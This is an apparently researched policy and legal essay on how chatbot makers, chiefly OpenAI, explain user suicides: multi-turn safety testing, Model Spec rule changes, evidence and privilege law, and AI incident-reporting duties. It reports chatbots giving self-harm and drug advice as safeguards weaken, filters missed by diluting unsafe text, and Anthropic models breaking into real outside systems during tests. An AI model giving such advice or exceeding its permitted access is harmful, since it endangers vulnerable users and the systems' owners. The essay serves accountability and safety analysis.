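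The August explanation passes only the first of the five tests for a public account. Other developers could recognise the problem, but they had too little detail to reproduce it, judge how common it was or check a fix. OpenAI hedged with "sometimes" and "may" but did not list what it had yet to find out.

OpenAI also wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", but didn't give a date. If it knew before April 2025, somebody decided to keep the product running while the company worked on a fix. If it found out later, its tests had missed the problem. These root causes call for different remedies.

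The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, believe OpenAI's tests were at fault. They cite the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It shows that GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when each test was a conversation with several rounds. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single-prompt tests before it launched GPT-4o.

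The inference is reasonable but unproven, since OpenAI may have run other, unpublished tests. The new conversations may also have been harder in ways unrelated to their length, so the 26.5-point drop does not measure the effect of length alone. The complaint accuses OpenAI of admitting the weakness only after the family had exposed its testing, but OpenAI had published the lower score 19 days before the family sued.

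### What researchers have found

Safety filters can catch less unsafe material as the text gets longer, even if the chatbot's behaviour does not change. *LongGuard* (2026) placed unsafe passages inside harmless text of different lengths and ran 15 filters on the results. On average, the share of unsafe material that the filters caught fell by more than half. When the harmless text was ordinary conversation, six of the filters caught an average of 68.7% at the shortest length and 27.3% when the text was 128 times as long. The paper argues that the filters did worse because the unsafe passage made up a smaller share of the text, whatever the total length.

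This should worry the imaginary company. Its old filter failed because it checked too little text. The new one checks the whole conversation, so it might miss a few alarming messages among hundreds about recipes. The company tested the new filter on conversations of more than 100 messages, but if most of those messages were about despair, the tests would not reveal this problem.

Some failures occur in short conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 conversations in which the user said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% after the opening message to 63.0% after one follow-up, then fell to 53.1% after another. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. These were medical questions, so they are closer to Bowen Wan's case than to Adam Raine's.

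*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) simulated conversations based on real cases of harm, including suicides, and divided each crisis into stages. It found that 54.8% of harmful replies came in the first two stages, when the person only hinted at distress. The models also did much worse at the most extreme stages. It concluded that existing safeguards react only once the danger is explicit. This fault differs from one that appears after hundreds of messages, although a user who drops hints for weeks could encounter both.

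Researchers have only recently begun to test conversations as long as those OpenAI was describing. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that earlier tests commonly ran three to ten turns. Its own tests were much longer and were repeated 50 times with different random starting points. A safe first reply did not reliably predict safe behaviour later. But adversarial tests imitate someone trying to defeat the safeguards, which many people in distress are not doing.

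A decline is not inevitable. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) evaluated a safety system built to follow a conversation as it develops. The system's judgments matched those of human annotators almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained any risk, but less closely on which message first showed it, and a late warning may do little to help a user in danger.

All of these results come from tests, and a company also needs to know how they compare with real use. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared four published sets of safety tests with 20,000 real conversations about mental health. OpenAI could do the same with its own logs and publish the totals.

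A developer who relied on OpenAI's explanation would test very long conversations, and might miss a failure that appears at the second message or one that depends on hints. In its May 2026 update, OpenAI was more specific about danger that emerges gradually, but did not say whether it had meant this by "degrade" nine months earlier.

### Did OpenAI loosen its rules on self-harm?

Adam Raine's parents offer another explanation in their amended complaint of October 2025, alleging that OpenAI twice loosened its written rules on self-harm to keep users engaged. Jay Edelson, their lead lawyer, called this an "intentional decision" in an interview with TIME. If he is right, longer tests would not have prevented the failure, because ChatGPT was partly doing what OpenAI wanted.

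Outsiders can check some of this against the published rules. The first row of the table relies on the passage of the 2022 guidelines that the complaint reproduces, and the other rows come from the Model Spec.

| Date | Rule on self-harm | Rule on continuing the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | None in the passage |
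| 8 May 2024 | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm", in a section on hazardous information | "Should not change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Same wording, under its own heading in a section on risky situations | "Should never change or quit the conversation" |

The passage in the 2022 guidelines is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the complaint describes. It requires ChatGPT to refuse requests for certain content, and Fortune (2023) described the guidelines in much the same way long before the lawsuit. A user who writes that life feels pointless has not requested such content. OpenAI also wrote in August 2025 that, since early 2023, it had trained its models to respond with empathy to people who want to hurt themselves and steer them towards help. If so, ChatGPT's behaviour had changed more than a year before the May 2024 rules.

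The family's lawyers overstate the February 2025 change. *News Alert* (2025), their summary of the amended complaint, says OpenAI "downgraded" its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care. OpenAI did move the ban to a section with a title like that, but it kept the wording and gave the rule its highest level of authority, which neither users nor developers can override. There is also an innocent explanation for the move. The same rule had covered both self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, had recommended separating them.

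The plaintiffs have a better argument about the instruction not to end a conversation, which OpenAI strengthened from "should not" to "should never". Their complaint calls this impossible to reconcile with the ban on encouraging self-harm. The two rules are compatible as written, because the ban outranks the guidance on mental health, so ChatGPT should refuse dangerous help and stay in the conversation. But a model trained to do both may fail to balance them.

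OpenAI had a reason for wanting ChatGPT to stay in conversations about suicide. Before the Raines sued, a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that users find it jarring when the chatbot cuts off such a conversation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Someone who has just confided in a chatbot might well take a refusal as another rejection. OpenAI could have made this argument in its public reply to the family in November 2025, but the post did not mention the rule changes.

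A change in the rules also does not prove that ChatGPT changed. When OpenAI published the first *Model Spec* (2024), it wrote that it had not yet used the document in its current form, though parts drew on earlier training guidance. It released GPT-4o five days later. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the rules are usually written to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind them. Another version is dated 11 April 2025, the day Adam died (OpenAI, 2025), so it can hardly have shaped the model he had been using.

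The lawyers also rely on timing. They say Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to 200 in March and 300 in April, and that the share with self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. They give no figure for February, so readers cannot tell whether the rise began before or after the rules changed on the 12th. The figure of 300 is also uncertain, because the complaint uses it both as his daily rate by April and as the number of messages he sent on a single day.

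At 300 messages a day, 17% would be about 50 with self-harm language, while the complaint elsewhere gives a figure of just over 20 flagged messages a week. The lawyers may have used different definitions. In any case, a teenager whose illness was getting worse might have written more, and more darkly, under any set of rules.

### What a change log could settle

OpenAI already publishes some of the records that would help. Its archive of the Model Spec goes back to February 2025 and has release notes, but does not include the 2024 version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the differences between the first two versions. OpenAI's *Changelog*, written for software developers, lists new models and features by date.

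Outsiders investigating a death would also need to know when each rule took effect for users and why the company changed it. Here is a log for the imaginary chatbot.

| Date | Part changed | Change | When it reached users | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Filter (version 4.2) | Reads the latest 20 messages instead of the whole conversation | Same day | Faster replies |
| 20 February | Written rules | Chatbot should no longer end conversations about suicide | 16 June, in version 5 | Users felt rejected |
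| 9 May | Filter (version 4.3) | Reads the whole conversation again | Same day | Fault found after a user's death |

The user died in March. The log rules out the change of 20 February as a cause, because no chatbot she used had been trained on the new rule. A journalist with only the published rules might blame that change because it came a few weeks before her death. The log also points to the change of 3 February, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about, and shows that the company had traded safety for speed, perhaps without realising it.

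A similar log could resolve much of the argument about Adam Raine. If OpenAI had not trained the GPT-4o version he used in March 2025 on the February rules, those rules cannot explain its replies. If it had, researchers with access to the versions from before and after that training could run the same test conversations on both. OpenAI could also report whether harmful replies became more common across all users after it released the new version, which would be much better evidence than one teenager's messages.

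Even a log with a column for reasons would not prove OpenAI's motive, because a company can choose a flattering reason. TIME notes that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them, and for that they need internal documents. Dates can also mislead. OpenAI (2025) issued a new Model Spec on 27 October, five days after the amended complaint. In December it announced new rules for users aged 13 to 17 (Gülen, 2025, *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play*). The lawsuit may have prompted either change, or OpenAI may have planned both before the family amended its complaint.

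### Do companies explain more when nobody has died?

OpenAI published its long account of the sycophantic update four days after it began the rollback. It named the model, gave the date of each step and admitted a bad decision. OpenAI has not done all three in any of its statements about a suicide.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was also fairly open about a different kind of incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It disclosed a fault in how it ran the tests, which a configuration error had connected to the internet, and separately criticised the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real.

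These examples suggest that companies explain more when nobody has died, but the cases also differ in other ways. Both incidents were short, and the companies could reconstruct them from their own records. Users had also seen the sycophantic replies, so OpenAI could not have hidden the problem. OpenAI also explained its actions soon after the Tumbler Ridge deaths, before anyone had sued, so lawsuits may discourage explanation more than deaths do.

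### Reasons for caution

A company may not know why its model behaved as it did. A neural network contains billions of numbers, and engineers cannot look up the one that produced a bad reply. Researchers can sometimes find part of the cause. *LongGuard*, for example, traced the filters' failures to a small set of components that retrieve information from the text. Nobody can promise such a finding for every death, so a company should be free to write "mechanism unknown". It would still know what it had tested, what warnings it had received and who had approved the launch. Those were the most useful parts of OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update, and staff could report them without understanding the network.

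Early explanations are also likely to be wrong sometimes. A company can deal with this by dating each explanation, stating how confident it is and leaving the old version online when it publishes a correction. OpenAI called its findings on sycophancy an early assessment, which was enough to warn readers. Waiting to publish is risky too, because other companies may have the same fault in the meantime.

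Some details could help people get around safeguards, but a company can usually leave those out and still publish useful results. *TAF-MED* reports its failure rates for different kinds of follow-up, and a reader can see from the rates alone how large the problem is. If anyone could exploit a weakness from a one-sentence description and the company cannot yet fix it, the company should tell other developers privately, say publicly that it is withholding something, and set a date for publishing the rest.

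The strongest case for secrecy concerns internal decisions. Competitors would like to know how OpenAI weighs its reward signals, and outsiders can learn from the failure without the exact figures. Employees may also stop putting doubts in writing if they expect to read them in the news. A company can protect them by reporting that "some expert testers" had concerns, as OpenAI did, without naming anyone or publishing their messages. It should still disclose that testers raised concerns and that managers overruled them. Otherwise other developers will conclude that they need a better test, when the company's testers had already noticed the problem.

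## What a company facing a lawsuit can say

Few defence lawyers would let a company announce that its managers had overruled its testers while a user's family was suing over the death. They would warn that the family could use the announcement in court and to demand more documents, that the company might lose the confidentiality of its legal advice, and that other families might sue. These risks are real, but they are much better reasons to avoid admitting fault than to withhold facts.

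### A company's own words as evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, but a company can't use that rule to keep out its own statements. Under federal and California law, a plaintiff can show the jury a company's blog post or a remark by its spokesperson. The company can still explain or contradict the statement at trial, but it is generally bound by what it admits in its formal answer to the complaint.

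A company has reason to fear that plaintiffs will quote its disclosures against it. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight states cited OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, when they sued the company in October 2026. The Raines' lawyers used test scores that OpenAI had published with GPT-5 to argue that the company had tested GPT-4o badly.

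Plaintiffs quote a company's reassurances as well as its admissions. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as evidence that it misled the public. A state can sue over a sentence such as "we have strong safeguards" if the company's own records contradict it, even though the sentence may look harmless to a lawyer because it admits nothing.

A factual statement is riskiest in later cases. OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. If a user died after such a conversation in 2026, the family could quote that post to show that OpenAI had known of the danger. In California, a jury can award punitive damages if a company consciously disregarded people's safety. Even if OpenAI had stayed silent, its emails and test results would eventually have shown what it knew. Silence could also have made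 matters worse, since failure to warn is one of the claims Edelson PC filed for the Raines.

Whether an apology can be used to prove fault depends on where the case is heard. California protects expressions of sympathy to a victim's family after an accident, but not an admission of fault in the same letter. Under British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006, nobody can use an apology to prove fault in a civil case, even if the person apologising accepted the blame. The Act would cover Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge if the victims had sued there. But the 41 suits over the shooting are in a federal court in California, and the federal rules of evidence don't specifically protect apologies.

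### Changes made after a death

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists because some companies might otherwise leave dangerous products unrepaired, fearing that juries would treat a repair as an admission of fault. Plaintiffs can still use the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes that.

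California gives companies less protection. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code excludes evidence of later repairs only when it is used to prove negligence or "culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured when a vehicle left the road blamed its aluminium gearbox. The California Supreme Court allowed the jury to hear that the manufacturer had later switched to iron, because he was suing under strict liability, which requires proof that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a defect unfixed, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the fix from a jury.

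| What the plaintiff wants to prove with a later fix | Federal Rule 407 | California section 1151 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Excluded | Excluded |
| A defect, under strict liability | Excluded | Allowed |
| A missing warning, under strict liability | Excluded | Allowed |
| Anything, if the fix came before this plaintiff's injury | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |

This difference could affect the two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, which both include strict liability claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 (The Star, *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, 2026). If it did so for safety reasons, the bank suing in state court could probably use the retirement as evidence of a defect. Soelberg's estate probably could not, because it is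 suing in federal court, where the federal rule generally applies even to claims under state law.

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service could change this. If the state court agreed, the strict liability claims would probably fail, and section 1151 would keep evidence of later fixes out of the remaining negligence claims. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

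The timing of a change also matters, because Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the harm. If OpenAI loosened some of its criteria for calling the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as O'Leary's letter suggests, the rule does not protect those changes.

Several federal courts have also held that the rule covers a repair but not the investigation that led to it. The imaginary company might therefore be able to stop a federal jury from hearing that version 4.3 of its chatbot reads the whole conversation. It would have more trouble excluding the fact that version 4.2 failed 62 of 200 tests.

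Keeping a fix secret achieves little under either rule, because plaintiffs can ask about it in discovery, and whether a judge admits it as evidence does not depend on whether the company announced it.

### Facts and legal advice

In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from the other side, but not the facts discussed in them. The imaginary company's engineers might email its lawyer that the safety filter read only the latest 20 messages. The plaintiffs can't demand that email, but they can ask the engineers under oath how the filter worked. The lawyer's opinion of the company's chances at trial also stays private.

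The law also protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Some companies try to extend this protection by having their lawyers hire the investigators. Capital One did this after hackers stole customers' data in 2019, but a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the investigators' report. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even if it had not expected a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

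Target ran two investigations after its 2013 data breach. One treated the breach as a business problem and the other helped its lawyers, and a court let the company withhold most of the lawyers' material. A chatbot company could do the same. Its engineers would establish what happened and write the public account, while a separate team helped the lawyers assess liability.

The company should avoid quoting its lawyers in public. If it announced that an outside law firm had found no negligence, the plaintiffs could argue that it had given up its privilege and must hand over the firm's whole report. Stating that a filter failed does not carry the same risk.

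A factual statement is also unlikely to widen discovery by much, because plaintiffs can already demand most relevant material that isn't privileged. In their request to the San Francisco Superior Court, lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs predicted discovery of "terabytes of electronically stored data" and the questioning of many witnesses. They would ask for OpenAI's safety tests even if the company had never mentioned any, though a blog post might help them request a specific test by name.

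### What courts keep secret

The public usually cannot see what the parties exchange in discovery. Judges often issue protective orders that limit how each side may use the other's confidential documents. These orders don't normally prevent a company from publishing its own documents. OpenAI could release its internal test results for GPT-4o even if an order barred the plaintiffs' lawyers from discussing them.

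Court filings are open to the public by default. Under California's rules, a judge may seal them only after finding an overriding interest that would probably be harmed if they were public. The order must be narrow, and the judge must find that no less restrictive measure would protect that interest. These limits don't apply to papers filed in disputes over discovery, so the public may never see some of the most informative arguments.

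Federal courts in California require "compelling reasons" to seal papers closely connected to the merits of a case. In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the risk of embarrassment or further lawsuits is not enough by itself. A company can ask a court to seal a user's medical history or a method of evading its filters, but it will struggle to seal records of its own mistakes.

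### Safety reports that are not confessions

Drug and device makers have the same worry about reporting deaths. Under US regulations (21 CFR 314.80 for drugs and 803.16 for devices), a report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused or contributed to the harm, and the company may deny that it did. This doesn't keep the report out of court, where a plaintiff may try to use it to show that the manufacturer knew about earlier injuries. Congress gave hospitals more protection. Private plaintiffs generally can't use a hospital's report about a device unless the hospital knew it was false.

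The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US plane crashes, has stronger protection. Aircraft makers take part in its investigations because they know the machines, but they may not send lawyers. Federal law bars anyone suing over a crash from using the board's report, which includes its conclusions about the probable cause. Under the board's regulations, its investigators' factual reports remain admissible in court. The public can read the board's conclusions, and families who sue can still prove the facts, but those families need their own experts to argue about the cause.

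The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send their analyses of errors to specialist safety organisations without making the analyses available to plaintiffs. Hospitals can learn from one another this way, but the public sees very little. Patients can still get their medical records.

The NTSB's approach would suit chatbot deaths best, since outsiders could read the whole explanation. But it relies on an independent investigator. If Congress protected a company's account of its own product in the same way, the company could choose which facts to keep from a jury. A safer law would exclude from evidence only the company's published explanation of the cause, and leave its logs, tests and internal messages available to plaintiffs.

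No US law appears to give a chatbot company's public account this kind of protection. Adding the FDA's disclaimer would at least make it harder for a plaintiff's lawyer to present the account as a confession.

### Do hospitals that admit errors face more claims?

In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients when it had made a mistake, apologising, and offering compensation. It defended itself when its review found that the care had been reasonable. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the programme was in full operation.

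| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 | −44% |

The Michigan study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across the state during the later years, so the programme may have caused only part of the improvement. In 2018, Kachalia and colleagues published a stronger study, which compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had similar programmes with other hospitals. The trend in new claims improved at some of the four. Compensation costs did not change significantly, and no hospital's liability got worse. Candour seems to have been safe for these hospitals, even if it did not save them as much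 as it appeared to save in Michigan.

An apology by itself may be less safe. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that state laws keeping doctors' apologies out of court did not reduce malpractice suits overall, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. One explanation is that an apology alerts patients to a mistake they would otherwise have missed. The Michigan hospitals also alerted patients, but they offered money and an explanation at the same time.

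A chatbot company that publishes an account alerts every user who might have had the same failure, whereas a hospital tells one family in private. The company could therefore face more suits even if its frankness makes each family much less likely to sue. Suppose the failure affected 400 users. If only 20 of them or their families know about it and half of those sue, the company faces 10 suits. If a public account raises the number who know to 200 and, because of its frankness, only a fifth of them sue, the company faces 40.

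The lawyers are therefore probably right that disclosure can bring more claims. But if those users were harmed, the extra suits come from people who have learned what happened to them, and the company can't fairly call that bad for the public. Disclosure would also bring some weak claims, because many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot that played no part in their deaths. A precise account could discourage some of these, since a lawyer could see that a client's relative had used a different version or had only short conversations.

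OpenAI has not avoided claims by staying silent. Calvert (2026) points out in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that law firms already advertise for clients whose relatives died after using chatbots. Some families may also sue because they are frustrated with a company's response. Sam Nelson, a California student, died in May 2025 after asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs. According to The Star, his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, told his story to journalists partly to alert OpenAI that its safeguards weren't working.

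She and her husband were reluctant to sue. Meetali Jain, the lawyer who contacted them, told them that publicity had not made OpenAI change course but that a lawsuit could. They sued in May 2026. Nobody can know whether a frank public reply from OpenAI would have prevented the lawsuit, but it would have weakened Jain's argument.

### What lawsuits reveal and settlements leave out

Even without a trial, the Raine suit has made more detail public than any of OpenAI's blog posts about suicide. The complaint describes what ChatGPT wrote to Adam. OpenAI's answer, which Calvert quotes, adds that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to respond to many of Adam's questions about self-harm. But each side chose its details to win the case, not to help another developer reproduce the failure.

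Rulings can settle questions for a whole industry. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI go ahead. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (The Star, 2025) reports that Conway rejected the argument "at least for now". She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at such an early stage. Calvert believes the First Amendment does protect chatbots' output, and argues that this protection would defeat most claims like Garcia's.

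In January 2026, the families suing Character.AI and Google moved to settle, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had contributed to Sewell Setzer's death. Character.AI and the families' law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. In the passage Calvert quotes, they did not name a safeguard that had failed. A trial would probably have made some of the company's internal records public.

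Families have good reasons to settle, since they get compensation without waiting years and avoid hearing strangers argue about their child's messages in court. A family could still ask for a factual account as a condition of settling, in place of a statement that praises the company. Courts generally don't accept a settlement as proof of liability for the claim it resolved. Other plaintiffs might still find a way to quote the account, so the company would have a reason to describe what the product did without conceding that it caused the death.

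### The California cases in December 2026

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court grouped the first 12 suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, over the objections of Matthew Raine and First County Bank. The court paused all of them until a trial judge took over, and during the pause no one could file a discovery motion or challenge a complaint. By May, the Raine case was still the only one in which OpenAI had filed a legal response, according to The Star.

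Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the group. At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Microsoft is also a defendant. In early August, Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). He warned the team to work together without undue delay.

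Tech Justice Law (2026) filed several new suits in October and expected them to join the group, which had 33 suits by 1 December. No court appears to have published a ruling by early December on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

OpenAI faces related suits in other courts. The Soelberg estate's case and the Tumbler Ridge cases are in federal court, and Bernard and Hendrix count nine state attorneys general, including Florida's, who are suing in their own states' courts. OpenAI's lawyers have to assume that whatever the company publishes will be offered as evidence in the court that protects it least.

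Swift reports that the California litigation could last for years. OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o, the model that most of the suits concern. If OpenAI waits for the courts before explaining what went wrong, other developers may not find out until several more generations of chatbots have been released.

### One sentence written three ways

When The New York Times asked about Sam Nelson's death, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", a statement The Star reprinted. The table gives three alternatives to that statement. The factual version assumes that OpenAI's records confirm the family's account and that its rules prohibited the advice.

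| Version | Sentence | Added legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | "We do not comment on pending litigation." | Almost none from the sentence itself; the company may still be liable for failing to warn other users |
| Factual | "Sam's last conversations were with GPT-4o, which gave him advice about drugs that our rules told it to refuse." | Moderate: evidence that the product did not work as intended, and that the company knew this from the date of the statement |
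| Admitting fault | "GPT-4o was defective, and its advice caused Sam's death." | Severe: evidence on the two most disputed questions in the case |

OpenAI's actual sentence is an awkward compromise. It said the version was no longer available, which drew attention to a later change that California plaintiffs may be able to use under strict liability. But it did not name the version, so other developers could not learn anything from it. OpenAI must also still preserve evidence after withdrawing the model, which probably means keeping a copy that experts can test.

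The factual sentence would make it somewhat harder for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT had worked properly, but the plaintiffs would probably establish the same facts from the chat logs and the company's written rules. OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT is a service, that the First Amendment protects its replies and that they did not cause Sam's death. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Times that finding a single cause is impossible in most of these cases.

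The admission of fault would damage all of those defences except the constitutional one. Other people suing over GPT-4o could quote the first half of the admission. Many liability insurance policies also forbid a company to admit liability without the insurer's consent, so OpenAI could lose its cover. The claim about causation might also be wrong, because OpenAI can see what the model wrote but not everything else that contributed to the death.

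A cautious lawyer could make the factual sentence less risky by cutting "that our rules told it to refuse". Other developers would still know which model to examine and what kind of advice to test for, and anyone could compare the replies with OpenAI's published rules.

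## What AI laws require companies to report, and to whom

If a law requires a company to report a death, the company's lawyers can influence the wording of the report but can't decide to withhold it. The table covers six sets of AI rules in the European Union, California and New York, as they stood in early December 2026. Only one probably requires a company to report a single user's suicide, and that report goes to a regulator, not the public.

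| Law | In force | Would one suicide trigger a report? | Recipient and deadline | Content | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Not for an ordinary chatbot | National authority, or the EU's AI Office if the same company made the model; 10 days | The incident, then an investigation and a fix | No reports |
| EU AI Act: the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Probably, if the company suspects its model played a part | AI Office; 10 days under a voluntary code | Nine items, including the root cause | No reports |
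| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Almost certainly not | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days | Four brief items | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Since January 2026; reports from July 2027 | No | Office of Suicide Prevention; once a year | Number of crisis referrals; safety procedures | Data from the reports |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Almost certainly not | New state AI office; 72 hours | Four brief items | Anonymous yearly summary from 2028 |
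| New York AI companion law (2025) | Since November 2025 | No | None | None | Nothing |

A duty Britain adopted in 2026 will require coroners, rather than the chatbot company, to notify Ofcom of most children's deaths.

### The European Union's two duties

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health".

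The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies this definition to high-risk systems. The maker must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause, and no later than 10 days after learning of the incident. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later. Like the maker of a medical device, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

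Most chatbots are not high-risk systems in this sense. The category covers AI in certain regulated products and AI intended for listed purposes such as hiring, education, border control and policing. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT at home isn't using it for any of those purposes.

Article 73 also does not cover any AI systems yet, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules that define them do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products, but left Article 73's starting date of August 2026 unchanged. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, interprets the change the same way in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

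The duty on makers of general-purpose models is more relevant to chatbots. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their makers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines in days, which the Act does not. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025.

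Signatories must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. They also promise to search police and media reports for incidents.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any actions the company recommends to the authorities. The final report adds related patterns, such as near misses, and a root cause analysis, which must describe the model's harmful outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An engineer at another company would want to read most of it, but the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model assessments, and only where necessary.

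Under the AI Act, the duty to report depends on the company's own suspicion, so a company can also avoid reporting by deciding that it suspects nothing. OpenAI told a court that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and a company that sincerely believed this could conclude that it had nothing to report. A drug company, by contrast, has to report a death if a doctor or relative suspects the medicine, even if the company disagrees.

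The duty may not cover smaller companies. The company behind an app like Chai, which adapted a language model built by others, might not count as the maker of a systemic-risk model. Signatories that have a channel for reporting incidents must tell such companies about it, but the code can't make those companies use it.

### Catastrophes and crisis referrals in the US laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly about catastrophes. Both apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and both require reports of a "critical safety incident". The law firm Wiley quotes New York's definition, which closely follows California's, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It covers four kinds of event:

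- someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, and a person is killed or injured;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without human oversight in a cyberattack or certain crimes, or evading control. The eight killings in Tumbler Ridge fall well short of the casualty threshold. Four hundred suicides caused by the same fault in a chatbot would probably not meet it either, because each would be a separate incident with one death.

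A bereaved family's best argument would be that the death involved a loss of control, which has no 50-person threshold. Neither law appears to define the term, but it is listed alongside stolen weights and models that deceive their developers, so it more naturally means that a developer can't direct or stop its model. That reading would probably exclude GPT-4o, which OpenAI could have withdrawn at any time. A lawyer could still argue that a chatbot that breaks its own safety rules is out of control.

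Even if an incident met the definition, the report would contain little. SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI, which publishes guidance for the insurance industry, lists the same four items for New York.

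California's other law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025), covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly as "capable of meeting a user's social needs". ChatGPT probably qualifies, although OpenAI might dispute this. The exemption for productivity tools covers only bots that people use solely for productivity.

From July 2027, companies must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The report must not include anything else, so a company that wanted to describe a death would have to do so elsewhere.

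The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. It could rise because more users were in danger, because the filter had improved, or because the company had gained users. An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits. The legislature dropped all three requirements. The final law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but not to report the resulting figure.

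New York's AI companion law, as enacted in 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. It does not require them to report how often they use the procedure or what happens when it fails.

### One invented death under three laws

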